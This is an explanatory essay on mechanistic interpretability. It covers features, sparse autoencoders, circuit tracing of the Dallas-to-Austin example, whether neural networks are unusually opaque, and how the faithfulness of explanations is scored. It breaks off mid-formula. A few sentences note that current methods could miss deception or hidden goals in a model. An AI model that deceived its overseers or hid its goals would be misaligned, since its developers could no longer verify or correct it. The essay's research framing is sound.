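# What counts as adequate insight into a neural network's internal computations

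## What can be seen inside a neural network

Interpretability is the branch of artificial intelligence research that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of this research that examines a network's internal computations and tries to explain how they produce its outputs. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on an enormous set of numbers, which are set by an automatic training process. Anyone with a copy of the network can read all of these numbers, but reading them explains very little because they are unlabelled and no single one accounts for an answer. Researchers therefore construct explanations, in which they claim, for instance, that a certain group of numbers stands for a city or that certain components carry out addition. Such an explanation might be accurate but far too long for anyone to follow,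 or easy to follow but wrong. The field has no settled standard for how good an explanation has to be, and for what purpose.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), traces the study of networks' internal workings to research in the 1980s on how networks spread a concept across many units. In 2014 Zeiler and Fergus visualised the inside of an image-recognition network and found that early layers detected edges and deeper ones responded to more complex patterns. By mid-2024 researchers could extract nameable concepts from language models with billions of adjustable numbers. The interpretability team at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, long pursued the most ambitious version of this work, trying to break a network down completely into understandable parts. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that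 over the past year the team has moved toward research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

### Weights, activations and layers

A neural network contains weights, which are numbers that training adjusts and then leaves fixed, and activations, which are numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. A question about Dallas and a question about rabbits pass through the same weights but produce different activations. The smallest unit, a neuron, multiplies its incoming numbers by weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as changing any negative total to zero. The result is one activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer works on the output of earlier layers.

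Most current language models are transformers, a design that splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of activations for every token. Write *h* for these lists. Each layer updates them in two steps:

*h′* = *h* + Attention(*h*)

*h″* = *h′* + MLP(*h′*)

The attention step moves information from one token's position to another's. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) step transforms the information at each position separately. Both steps add their results to the existing values, so the final state is the sum of the starting values and everything the components contributed, which makes the computation easier to take apart. After the last layer, the network turns the state at the final position into a probability for every possible next token.

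Developers choose this architecture, the broad type of training text and the algorithm that adjusts the weights. As it works through the text, the algorithm changes the weights slightly so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Nobody writes a rule about state capitals; as Barez and colleagues put it, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compares the process to growing a plant. The gardener chooses the species, water, sunlight and trellis, but the exact shape emerges by itself.

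### Features, circuits and the tools for finding them

Some individual neurons respond to things a person can recognize. In image networks, researchers found neurons that responded to cars and others that responded to wheels. Most neurons in language models respond to many unrelated things, so researchers have turned to features. A feature is a pattern of activations, usually across many neurons, that stands for something a person can name, such as Texas. In the simplest picture, a feature is a direction in the space of activations, and the distance that the activations at some point in the network extend along it measures how strongly the concept is present. Barez and colleagues require that a feature also influence the model's behaviour, not just correlate with the concept.

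The usual explanation for why one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts is superposition, the idea that a network stores many features in the same neurons. A space with a thousand dimensions has room for only a thousand directions at exact right angles to one another, but for vastly more that are nearly at right angles. A network could use these directions to store many more concepts than it has neurons. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models, and Lecomte and colleagues showed in 2024 that neurons can respond to several unrelated concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

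A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. Activations go in. Out comes a short list of active features, each with a strength, from a learned dictionary that is usually much larger than the number of activations. The training penalises two things together:

loss = (reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term pushes the autoencoder to rebuild the original activations accurately from its list. The second keeps the list short, and λ sets the balance between them. People or other language models then name each feature by reading the texts that activate it most. Anthropic found over 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, and Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more. A second training run may not produce a dictionary with the same features.

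A circuit is a set of connected components that carry out one behaviour. The components can be parts of the architecture, such as attention units, or they can be features. To find a circuit, researchers start from a behaviour, or from a single prompt and answer, and end with a diagram of what the components pass to each other.

A probe is a simpler tool. It is a small classifier that predicts one property of an input, such as whether a sentence is true, from the network's activations. To train it, a researcher collects activations from many inputs and labels each input with that property. Other tools, such as the Jacobian lens, output words for the concepts that the model represents in a middle layer's activations. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved version of this lens in *Circuits Updates*.

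Researchers can also intervene in a network rather than only observe it. They remove, replace or amplify activations while the network runs, then compare the output with what the undisturbed network produces. In a well-known case, Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in a version of Claude called "Golden Gate Claude". The model then brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.

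### The capital of the state containing Dallas

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) combined these pieces to study a very small problem. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model that Anthropic released in October 2024, the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model continued with "Austin", which it gave a probability of 98%. A person would reach this answer in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. A network could produce the same output by taking those two steps or by reproducing an ending memorised from a similar sentence in training, with no Texas step.

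To tell the two apart, the researchers built a "replacement model", using a method described in the companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder, to imitate Claude's MLP steps using 30 million features in place of the original neurons. The imitation is imperfect, so for each prompt they added correction terms that make up the difference between the two models. Nobody can interpret these terms, but they show how much the features leave out. The researchers copied the attention pattern from the original model and held it fixed instead of trying to imitate attention.

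They could then trace backward from "Austin" to see which features had contributed to it, and which earlier features had contributed to those. The result is an attribution graph, in which the points are features and the lines are their influences on one another. The researchers removed the parts with little effect, read the example texts for the remaining features, and grouped related ones by hand. One group held features for Texas-related contexts not specific to Dallas or Austin. Another held features for the idea of a capital, including one that is also active on a Chinese question about the capital of Guangdong. A third group raised the probability of naming a capital, and a fourth raised the probability of "Austin" in particular.

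In the finished diagram, the "Dallas" features, with some help from "state", activate the "Texas" group. Separately, "capital" activates "say a capital". "Texas" and "say a capital" then jointly promote "Austin". Another line runs straight from "Dallas" to "say Austin", so a direct association seems to be present alongside the two-step route.

The account so far describes the replacement model, but the next experiments were on Claude itself. The researchers suppressed one group of features at a time by setting those features to a negative multiple of their normal strength. They had settled the labels and groupings before measuring the effects. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but had little effect on "say a capital", and the model's output shifted to other state capitals, with Albany and Sacramento each at a probability of about a third. Suppressing "say a capital" produced continuations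 that were not capitals. Suppressing "Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 98% to below 10%.

The researchers then replaced the "Texas" features with those for another state. They ran the same sentence with Oakland instead of Dallas and found that features for California now occupied the position of the "Texas" group. They went back to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the California ones. The model answered "Sacramento", even though the prompt still contained the word "Dallas". The researchers repeated this with other places, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the following results.

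| City in the second prompt | Features put in place of "Texas" | Multiplier | Top answer to the Dallas prompt | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland | California | 2 | Sacramento | 97% |
| Savannah | Georgia | 2 | Atlanta | 78% |
| Vancouver | British Columbia | 8 | Victoria | 92% |
| Shanghai | China | 8 | Beijing | 66% |
| Thessaloniki | Byzantine Empire | 8 | Constantinople | 93% |

This result is hard to explain by memorisation alone. If the model had simply stored "Austin" as the ending of a sentence about Dallas, features for the Byzantine Empire should not change the answer to "Constantinople". A later part of the computation seems to take whichever territory the features represent and supply its capital. This explanation does not fully account for the results, since the three territories that are not US states needed a much stronger intervention. Lindsey and colleagues suggest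 that the features for these territories may fit less naturally into the mechanisms this prompt activates.

Training a probe for "Texas" would have taken much less work, but it would not have been enough, because a probe can find information in activations that play no part in the answer. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, showed this in another model, the openly available Qwen2.5-7B, using prompts that asked for the capital of the country in which a given city lies. At the last token of the prompt, a probe could identify the unwritten country with 92% to 100% accuracy from the twelfth layer on. Yet when Merin replaced the network's whole state at that position, the answer did not change. At an earlier position, replacing only the part that encoded the country changed the answer 79 percentage points more often than replacing a random part did.

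The Texas example is a single sentence, so it may not be typical. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) wrote 100 two-step capital questions, half about US states and half about countries, and traced them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. A language model grouped the features, a task people had done for Claude. It found a group for the middle step in 97 cases, and in two of the other three the features were present but the model had missed them. This count is weaker evidence than it looks, because the labelling model saw each question and could infer which middle step to expect. The interventions are more persuasive, because suppressing the middle step lowered the probability of the right answer and doubling its strength raised it, even on questions that Gemma had initially got wrong.

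### Five questions about the Texas step

Suppose someone claims that Claude represents "Texas" as an intermediate step before answering "Austin". One can ask at least five questions about that claim, and a good answer to one does not guarantee a good answer to the next.

- Is it true of the computation? The diagram describes an imitation of Claude, with correction terms that nobody can interpret. The swaps are better evidence, because they acted on Claude itself. Researchers call the closeness of the match faithfulness, and they have several formal measures of it.
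- Is it the only account that fits? *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces the same Dallas sentence in Gemma-2 2B and describes a route through attention. There, the MLP step in layer 17 adds a feature at the word "is", and this causes an attention unit in the next layer to look for geographic associations at "Dallas". That may be the same mechanism from another side, since the Claude graphs take attention as given. It may also be a rival. Whether the evidence can single out one explanation is the problem of identifiability.
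- Can a person use it? The tidy diagram is a hand-made simplification of a much larger graph. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, puts the work of understanding such circuits at a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words.
- Would the method have caught a fault? The Dallas prompt had no fault to catch. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they drew their published examples from the successes.
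- Is it enough for a decision? Someone deciding whether to release a model has to worry about deception and hidden goals as well as geography. Lindsey and colleagues write that a clean result from their present methods should do little to reassure anyone that a model is safe, because the methods could easily have overlooked the problem.

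## Are neural networks more opaque than earlier technologies?

To learn how Claude got from "Dallas" to "Austin", its developers had to build a model that imitates it and then intervene on the original. Amodei calls this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology". The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* starts from the premise that developers cannot fully understand their most advanced systems, and recommends that US agencies treat this as a drawback when they buy AI.

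If Amodei is right, experience with other machines offers little guidance on how much understanding is enough. Otherwise, doctors and engineers may offer some guidance, because they have long had to decide when to trust things they could not explain. Whether he is right depends largely on what "opaque" means, because the word covers at least four different complaints.

### Four meanings of "opaque"

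Jenna Burrell's influential 2016 article on machine learning distinguished three kinds of opacity. A system may be opaque because its owner keeps it secret, as when a lender refuses to say how it scores applicants. It may be opaque because the person looking at it cannot read code. Or even experts may be unable to understand it, because the network computes in thousands of dimensions and people do not reason that way. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this "cognitive mismatch". *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that Burrell separated the three kinds because each needs a different remedy. A court can order the lender to publish its formula, and a course can teach someone to read code, but neither helps with a cognitive mismatch.

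Opacity also depends on the observer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) applies this to the military, where a system may be understandable in principle but still opaque to the soldier who has to use it. In 2009, the philosopher Paul Humphreys defined a process as epistemically opaque to a person X at a time *t* if X does not know, at *t*, all of its "epistemically relevant elements" (quoted in Creel, *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, 2020). On this definition, a process can stop being opaque to X as X learns more. Humphreys used a stronger term, essential opacity, for processes whose relevant elements X could never know.

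Which elements are relevant also depends on who X is. *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) observes that for many people, a network's weights are not the relevant ones. Someone refused a mortgage, for example, wants to know whether the reason was their income or an old debt, and a list of two billion weights would not help them find out.

Burrell's cognitive mismatch conflates two problems, the size of the network and the lack of a description that says what its parts are for. A language model with two billion weights performs roughly four billion multiplications and additions to produce one token. A person doing one a second, without sleep, would need about 127 years. Humphreys partly blamed the speed of computers for this kind of opacity. Creel answers that speed hardly matters, since a programmer can read the log after the program has finished, but the log of a computation this large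 is too long to read.

A very small network shows why length is not the whole trouble. It has two inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, each of which is 0 or 1, and it computes:

*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

*h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1)

*y* = *h*₁ − 2*h*₂

Anyone can follow this arithmetic. With both inputs at 0, *y* is 0. With one input at 1, *h*₁ is 1 and *h*₂ is 0, so *y* is 1. With both at 1, *h*₁ is 2 and *h*₂ is 1, so *y* is 0. The network outputs 1 when exactly one input is on. The unit *h*₁ counts the inputs that are on, and *h*₂ detects when both are on and cancels the count. Someone could follow every step without noticing this, and so miss how the network works. Even someone who notices it can't work out from the numbers what the inputs stand for. The numbers would be the same for two switches that control one staircase light and for a rule that two votes must differ. In a large network, nobody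 has described what most of the parts are for.

Creel distinguishes between knowing which algorithm a program carries out (functional transparency), knowing how the code carries it out (structural transparency), and knowing what happened when the program ran on particular hardware with particular data (run transparency). Any of these can be missing while the others are present. Scientists who fly telescopes on balloons may know their algorithm and their code and still get corrupted data, because cosmic rays flip bits in the hardware. The developers of a large network know the code and the training algorithm, and they can log a run completely. But they lack functional transparency, because they do not know the algorithm that training produced.

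A complete account of the training procedure also would not tell them what the network had learned from its data. In 2014 Baldi and colleagues trained networks to pick out interesting events among simulated particle collisions. Physicists usually give such programs quantities they have calculated themselves, such as the mass of a particle that decayed before it reached the detector. Other methods did much worse without these quantities. Deep networks did almost as well with only the less processed measurements, so they had apparently learned something equivalent to them. The accuracy figures did not show what form it took.

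### The argument for "unprecedented"

Amodei's claim is about this last kind of opacity, the missing description. His essay does not set out the argument in steps, but the argument seems to require three premises.

1. The makers of earlier technologies understood how their products worked.
2. The makers of neural networks do not understand how theirs work.
3. The difference is one of kind, and does not come only from networks being larger or more complicated.

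Amodei discusses only one earlier technology in any detail, ordinary software. A video game character speaks a line, or a food delivery app lets customers tip the driver, because a programmer wrote the software to do that. When a language model summarises a financial document, nobody can say at a precise level why it chose certain words over others. This comparison gives decent support to the third premise, at least for small programs. But the premise covers the whole history of technology, and software is less than a century old.

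A footnote in the same essay makes the claim harder to defend. In it, Amodei grants that people understand many systems, and sometimes control them, "at the level of principles but not in detail". His examples are economies, snowflakes, cellular automata (grids of cells that change according to simple fixed rules), human evolution and the development of the human brain. Most of these are not products, so they do not contradict the first premise outright, but they suggest that it is common to know the rules by which something forms without being able to say why it came out as it did.

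The comparison between training a network and growing a plant also makes it harder to argue that networks are more opaque than earlier technologies. Farmers grew crops for some ten thousand years before anyone knew what a gene was. If networks are like plants in this respect, their opacity has a precedent in one of the oldest technologies.

### Technologies that worked before anyone could explain them

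The first premise is false as it stands, as several well-known technologies show.

| Technology | In use from | What its makers or users knew | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engine | 1712 | What every valve and cylinder was for | A theory of heat and work, which came between 1824 and about 1850 |
| Systematic livestock breeding | 1760s | Which animals tended to have good offspring | The laws of inheritance, which biologists accepted only after 1900 |
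| Ether anaesthesia | 1846 | The dose and its effects | An account of how ether removes consciousness, which is still incomplete |
| Aspirin | 1897 | The molecule, the dose and its effects | Its main action in the body, until 1971, and a detailed molecular account, until 1995 |
| Climate models | 1960s | What each part of the program was meant to do | An account of how the parts and their many repairs jointly produce a result |

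The steam engine is a weaker counterexample than it seems to the claim that neural networks are more opaque than earlier technologies. Thomas Newcomen built engines that pumped water out of mines, and James Watt later made them burn far less coal, both without knowing the laws of thermodynamics. Although they lacked this general theory, either man could have explained what each part of his engine was for. The developers of a neural network are in nearly the opposite position, since they know the exact mathematics of every step but cannot say what most of the parts do.

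Medicine offers a closer comparison. Aspirin was on sale for about seventy years before John Vane showed that it blocks the body's production of prostaglandins, substances involved in pain and inflammation. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for more than half a century without an agreed explanation of how it steadies mood. The leaflet for modafinil, a drug that keeps people awake, has said that its mechanism is unknown. An essay excerpted by The Living Library gives another example, deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes to treat movement disorders such as Parkinson's disease. When the essay appeared, the treatment had been widely used for over twenty years, and no one could explain how it worked.

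Neural networks differ from these cases because the unexplained machinery is inside the product itself, whereas the makers here understood their product, a molecule or an electrode, but not the patient. Still, patients buy aspirin to relieve pain, and for most of its history no one could explain how it did that.

Anaesthesia has gone longest without a full explanation. Around 1900 Hans Meyer and Ernest Overton found that the more readily an anaesthetic dissolves in oil, the less of it a patient needs. This suggested that anaesthetics act on the fatty membranes of nerve cells. Later work pointed to proteins in those membranes, and researchers have now identified several that matter. Surgeons rely on the drugs every day, although researchers still disagree about how these effects add up to a loss of consciousness.

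Selective breeding is the nearest precedent for training a neural network. In the 1760s the Leicestershire farmer Robert Bakewell began to improve sheep by choosing which animals to mate, and he judged his choices by the lambs. He did not know how inheritance worked, and Charles Darwin wrote in 1859 that the laws governing it were still "quite unknown". Training a network resembles breeding more than engineering because it also selects for results, however they come about. Breeders also got traits they had not selected for. Chickens bred for fast growth, for instance, often have leg problems. A sheepdog is an even closer match to a trained network, because it is the product of deliberate selection, it does fairly varied work on spoken command, and nobody can tell what it is thinking by examining its brain.

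The remaining technology is software, which Amodei contrasts with neural networks. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* describes an old ideal of computation. In revolutionary France, teams of human computers produced large mathematical tables. Each person needed to understand only one step, and a master mathematician could check the whole. Charles Babbage modelled his calculating engine on this arrangement. The post contrasts this ideal with Adam Smith's 1776 remark that the number of people whose work goes into a common labourer's possessions "exceeds all computation".

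Large programs have become less like Babbage's ideal and more like Smith's economy. In Creel's account, climate models grow as programmers add modules for clouds, ocean currents, ice and vegetation. The modules do not fit together at first, so programmers add kludges, which are local repairs made to get the program running rather than for any theoretical reason. After enough of these, nobody can say for certain which algorithm the whole model carries out. Errors can also go unnoticed in software that a whole field uses. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a project to map the universe's expansion, ran the same calculation in two standard cosmology packages and found coding errors that their colleagues had not known about.

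Such programs still differ from a network. Someone wrote each line of a climate model for a reason, even if only that the program crashed without it, and a confused maintainer can sometimes ask that person or read the comments. Nobody wrote the weights in a language model, so Amodei's third premise holds up well as a contrast between software and neural networks, though it does not distinguish networks from sheep.

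### Testing in place of explanation

A defender of the claim can accept all of these cases and reply that, unlike networks, the older technologies did narrow tasks, failed in familiar ways, and had been in use for a long time, so people could manage without an explanation of them.

Ether is easier to test than a language model because its use is narrower. An anaesthetist needs it to do one thing and can watch whether it does. People ask a language model for legal advice, computer code and comfort after a bereavement, and no tester can list every use in advance.

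Some failures of earlier technologies became familiar because people studied them. Steamboat boilers exploded so often in the early nineteenth century that in the 1830s the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia spent years investigating why, with money from the US government. Still, neural networks do fail in ways that people would not expect from their ordinary performance. Students at MIT altered the pixels of a cat photograph so slightly that it looked unchanged, and Google's image classifier, which was normally very accurate, identified it as guacamole.

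Doctors have had about 180 years to learn what ether does, whereas a language model is often out of date within a year or so. Its successor has different weights, so some of what people have learned about the old model no longer applies.

These replies replace the claim that networks are harder to explain than any earlier technology with the claim that going without an explanation is riskier for networks, because testing does less to make up for the lack of one. The new claim is easier to defend, but two medical cases count somewhat against it, because in both of them testing was a better guide than the available explanation. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because of a plausible theory that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong. Researchers also had reasons to expect that high doses of beta-carotene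 and retinol would protect people at risk of lung cancer, but they stopped the trial early when the people taking the supplements developed more cancer and died at a higher rate.

Some writers on medical ethics conclude that careful testing should come first and that a general preference for simpler, more explainable models leads to deaths. One of them calls this preference a "lethal prejudice". *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* replies that clinicians may prefer an interpretable system to a more accurate black box, and that designers should take this into account. Clinicians' preference does not by itself show that patients do better with interpretable systems, but it matters because, as Creel notes, doctors sometimes don't use a diagnostic aid that gives no reasons, even if it has been shown to reduce errors.

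Testing a model's predictions may also fail to show whether it is safe to act on them. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues described models trained on hospital records that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. This was correct for the patients in the records, because hospitals had sent those with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra care saved them. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide who could safely go home, some patients with asthma would have died. Checking the model against more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the prediction would still have been correct. Someone had to see that the model was using asthma to predict a lower risk and know why the records showed that pattern.

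The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain uses the term "intellectual debt" for accepting an answer first and leaving the explanation for later. The passage in The Living Library comes from his essay on the subject. Accepting an unexplained answer is often worthwhile, and few people would refuse a life-saving drug because its mechanism was unknown. The worry is that many unexplained answers, used together, might interact. Among *n* unexplained drugs, *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs might interact badly. That is 45 pairs for ten drugs and 4,950 for a hundred, not counting combinations of three. A pharmacologist who knows how each drug works can rule out most of the pairs without a trial.

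Neural networks increasingly work on one another's outputs, and systems that interact this way can go wrong even when none of them is opaque. In 2011 the biologist Michael Eisen looked into why a book about flies was on sale at Amazon for over $1.7 million. One seller set its price each day at 0.9983 times its rival's, and the rival set its own at 1.27059 times the first seller's. Both rules are easy to understand, but together they raised the price by about 27% a day.

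### How much the makers do know

Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, disputes the second premise, that developers do not understand their networks, and calls the complaint a "category error". Kroll argues that people built the system and decided to use it for something, so they must have had grounds for thinking it fit for that purpose. Outsiders can ask what those grounds were and compare the system's inputs with its outcomes without examining its internals. Kroll points to aviation, where systems are very complex but still come with strong guarantees. Engineers begin with properties that must always hold. For example, moving a control must move the matching surface on the wing, so they fit several actuators in case one fails. Kroll considers it "malpractice" for a company to release a system without comparable grounds, and does not accept the mystery of the system as an excuse.

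This argument is persuasive about responsibility, but it is less good as an answer to Amodei. Kroll's main examples, such as credit scoring and choosing advertisements, have one purpose and an obvious measure of success. An aircraft engineer can state exactly what the wing must do, but nobody knows how to state "does not deceive its users" as a property of weights and activations. Testing the outputs is also an awkward way to look for deception. Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them. Kroll also accepts that systems which learn from data are generally hard to understand at the level of mechanism, and the second premise amounts to little more than that.

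The better objection to calling neural networks more opaque than earlier technologies is that researchers have unusually complete access to them, even though they cannot explain them. In 1976 the computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote that programs are not black boxes, because people designed them and "we can open them up and look inside", a remark that Sudmann's *On the Media-political Dimension of Artificial Intelligence* uses as an epigraph. Their first reason does not apply to the part of a neural network that training produced, since nobody designed it. Their second reason applies better to neural networks than to almost any other complicated object, because researchers can record every activation, run the same input twice and get the same numbers, and change an activation and then restore it.

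This kind of experiment is harder to do with an anaesthetic. In 2003 Jurd and colleagues bred mice with a single altered building block in one of the brain's receptors. Two common anaesthetics, propofol and etomidate, then no longer stopped the mice from pulling away from a painful stimulus, which was strong evidence that the drugs work partly through that receptor. As in the Dallas experiment, the researchers changed one part and checked whether the effect remained. But they needed a new strain of mouse to do it, and no one can make such a change in a patient, whereas swapping Texas for California took a few more runs of a program. Amodei makes a similar point when he invites neuroscientists into interpretability, where data are much easier to collect from artificial neural networks than from living brains.

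If "opaque" means that people cannot access the internals, large networks are among the least opaque complex things, but only for those who have the weights. Many companies keep the weights of their best models private, so for everyone else the obstacle is the secrecy on Burrell's list.

### The comparison with human minds

People make most important decisions, and, as a post on Crooked Timber (2026) remarks, human minds are often opaque to each other and sometimes to themselves. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli, Knott and colleagues use this to object to much of the worry about opaque algorithms. They suspect that critics overestimate how transparent human decision makers are, and so hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard.

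Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, restates the objection as two premises: opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers, and if they are, it is a mistake to demand that they be more transparent. The evidence for the first premise is that the reasons people give after making a decision often do not match the process that led to it. Andrea Bonezzi at New York University and colleagues argue that critics miss this because people wrongly believe they understand human decision-making better than they understand algorithms (reported in Young, 2022).

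Hill accepts the first premise but disputes the second, arguing that human opacity is stable, similar across people, and safe. Nobody can say in detail how the brain makes someone duck when a bat swings toward their eyes, but people reliably duck. Neural networks are built from different data, with different designs and goals, and they change quickly. Their internal processes might lead to choices that no person would make, or to new forms of discrimination that are harder to spot than the old ones. Hill adds that a group of humans who varied this much and changed this fast would deserve the same distrust. On this view, critics apply the same standard to humans and machines, and machines do worse by it.

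"Safe" is the weakest part of this, since people have started wars from motives they could not explain. The point about uniformity is much better. People can predict a stranger by using their own mind as a rough model, and this works often enough for a society to function. It may also work to some degree for a network trained on human writing, but nobody knows how well or where it fails.

Other philosophers defend a higher standard for machines on more practical grounds. Zerilli and colleagues want automated decisions explained in the terms people use for one another, such as beliefs and aims. That may be enough for someone who wants to know why a program rejected their application. If an automated car brakes hard on an empty road, "it believed there was an obstacle" may be a fair description, but an engineer who has to repair the car needs to know which part produced the belief. People also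 have a right to keep their thoughts private, which limits how far anyone may examine a judge's thinking, while software has no comparable right, though its owner may have trade secrets.

Scale also makes a model's flaws more widespread, but it makes the model easier to test. A doctor's blind spot harms only that doctor's patients, while a flaw in a widely used model appears wherever the model runs. But a hospital can run the model on ten thousand old cases in an afternoon, then change one detail in each and run it again. No doctor would review that many cases twice, and the first review would influence the second.

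### What is left of the claim

If Amodei means that people have almost never relied on a product whose working they could not explain, the claim is wrong, and the plant comparison in the same essay helps to show why. A narrower claim is much harder to refute. No earlier technology seems to have combined such a wide range of uses with so little knowledge of the parts and so little time to learn from experience. Developers now make general-purpose systems by an automatic search. Nobody designed any part of what the search produces, and people can explain the purpose of only a small fraction of the parts. The next system arrives before anyone has much experience with the last. Breeders have long worked with animals whose parts nobody designed, and doctors have long used drugs they only partly understood. But Bakewell's sheep had a narrow range of uses, and doctors have had time to learn from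 experience with ether, which is the same substance today that Boston surgeons used in 1846.

Even this version of the claim is only about the present. Researchers can read the activations, and nothing in the historical record suggests that people could never describe a large network the way they can describe the one with two inputs. The large network would be hundreds of millions of times larger, and anyone who described it would have to show that the description matched what the network computes.

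## Does an explanation match the computation?

An explanation is faithful if it matches what the network computes. Correct predictions are not enough to show this. Someone who believes that a calculator multiplies by looking up answers in a table will predict every product correctly but be wrong about how the calculator works. Faithfulness is a matter of degree, since any explanation shorter than the network leaves something out.

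Researchers cannot directly measure whether an explanation matches a network's computation. Instead, they isolate the part of the network that the explanation names, usually a circuit, and check how well it reproduces the network's outputs. They call the result a faithfulness score, which is a little misleading because two different computations can produce the same outputs. A high score is evidence for the explanation, but how strong that evidence is depends on what the researchers did to the network to get the score.

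### From presence to organisation

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) separates several claims that are easy to confuse. Many of its examples come from neuroscience, which faced the same problems decades earlier.

The weakest claim is that information is present in the activations. A probe can establish this, but the network may not use what the probe finds, as Merin's probe for unwritten countries showed. Similarly, researchers can read an object's category from activity in many parts of a person's visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorise the object.

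To show that a network uses some information, a researcher has to remove or change it and see whether the behaviour changes. Even then, the role of the component that carried the information may be unclear. For example, zebra finches recover their song after permanent damage to a certain brain region, but suddenly silencing that region breaks down the song at once because it disrupts other circuits downstream. The breakdown therefore doesn't show that the region produces the song. Hu and colleagues ask researchers to state what operation a component performs and to test predictions that a rival account would not make, including some about what stays the same.

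We can know what each part does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, neurons in a motor area on both sides of its brain become active. Each side might hold the plan on its own, or the two might depend on each other. Researchers briefly silenced one side and found that its activity soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Apparently, either side can hold the plan and restore it in the other, which the researchers could not have learned by silencing only one side.

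Hu and colleagues caution that the choice to look at neurons, features or circuits is itself a hypothesis, and the behaviour may be organised at another level. They also caution that every result depends partly on how the researchers measured it.

### Changing activations on purpose

For claims that go further than saying information is present, nearly all the evidence comes from interventions. The simplest is ablation, in which a researcher overwrites a component's activations to remove their contribution. The researcher can replace them with zeros, but the rest of the network may rely on the component's usual average, so zero can be an abnormal value. Mean ablation uses that average, computed over many inputs. Resample ablation uses the component's activations from a different input. Both methods remove information that varies between the inputs, such as which name comes next, but keep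 what the inputs have in common, such as the fact that a name comes next.

Activation patching is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second input. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, illustrate it with landmarks:

1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and store the activations of one component.
2. Run the model on "The Colosseum is in", which it completes with "Rome".
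3. Run the Colosseum sentence again, but put the stored activations in place of the component's own.
4. Check whether the answer moves from "Rome" toward "Paris".

If it does, the component matters for recalling where a landmark is. The size of the effect is

effect = *M*(normal run) − *M*(patched run)

where *M* is a score computed from the output, such as how strongly the model prefers "Rome" to "Paris". A narrower version, path patching, changes only what one component sends to another, so that everything else still receives the original activations.

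An interchange intervention tests a more detailed hypothesis. For example, a model should continue the text "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to" with "Mary". One hypothesis is that the model stores whether the first or the second name is repeated, and then outputs the other name. To test whether certain activations store this position, a researcher can copy them into the original run from a run on the same text with "John and Mary" at the start, where the repeated name comes first. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now avoid the first name in the original text, Mary, and answer "John". The correct answer to both texts is "Mary", so the patch cannot have produced "John" by carrying over the other text's answer. The usual score is the share of such pairs on which the output changes as the hypothesis predicts.

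Causal scrubbing swaps activations in ways that should not change the model's behaviour if the hypothesis is right. If those activations store only the position of the repeated name, then activations from any sentence with the repeated name in the same position should work equally well, even if the names are different. The researcher makes every swap that the hypothesis allows and checks whether the behaviour stays the same. If it does not, the activations carried something that the hypothesis left out. The test is demanding, but its full form treats every path from input to output separately. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, consider it often impractical.

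### Scoring a circuit

To score a circuit, researchers usually run the network on a clean input while holding everything outside the circuit at the values it had on a corrupted input. The corrupted input is a near copy that lacks the information needed for the answer. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, define the circuit's faithfulness as the share of the behaviour that it recovers:

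recovered share = (circuit − corrupted) / (intact − corrupted)

Suppose the intact network scores 4.0 on some behaviour, the same network scores 0 on the corrupted input, and the circuit alone scores 3.2. The circuit recovers 3.2 of the 4.0-point gap, or 80%. This percentage depends on the baseline, which is the score on the corrupted input. If the baseline had been 2.0, the circuit would have recovered only 1.2 of a 2.0-point gap, or 60%.

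Barez and colleagues give formulas for two related properties:

sufficiency = score with only the circuit active / intact score

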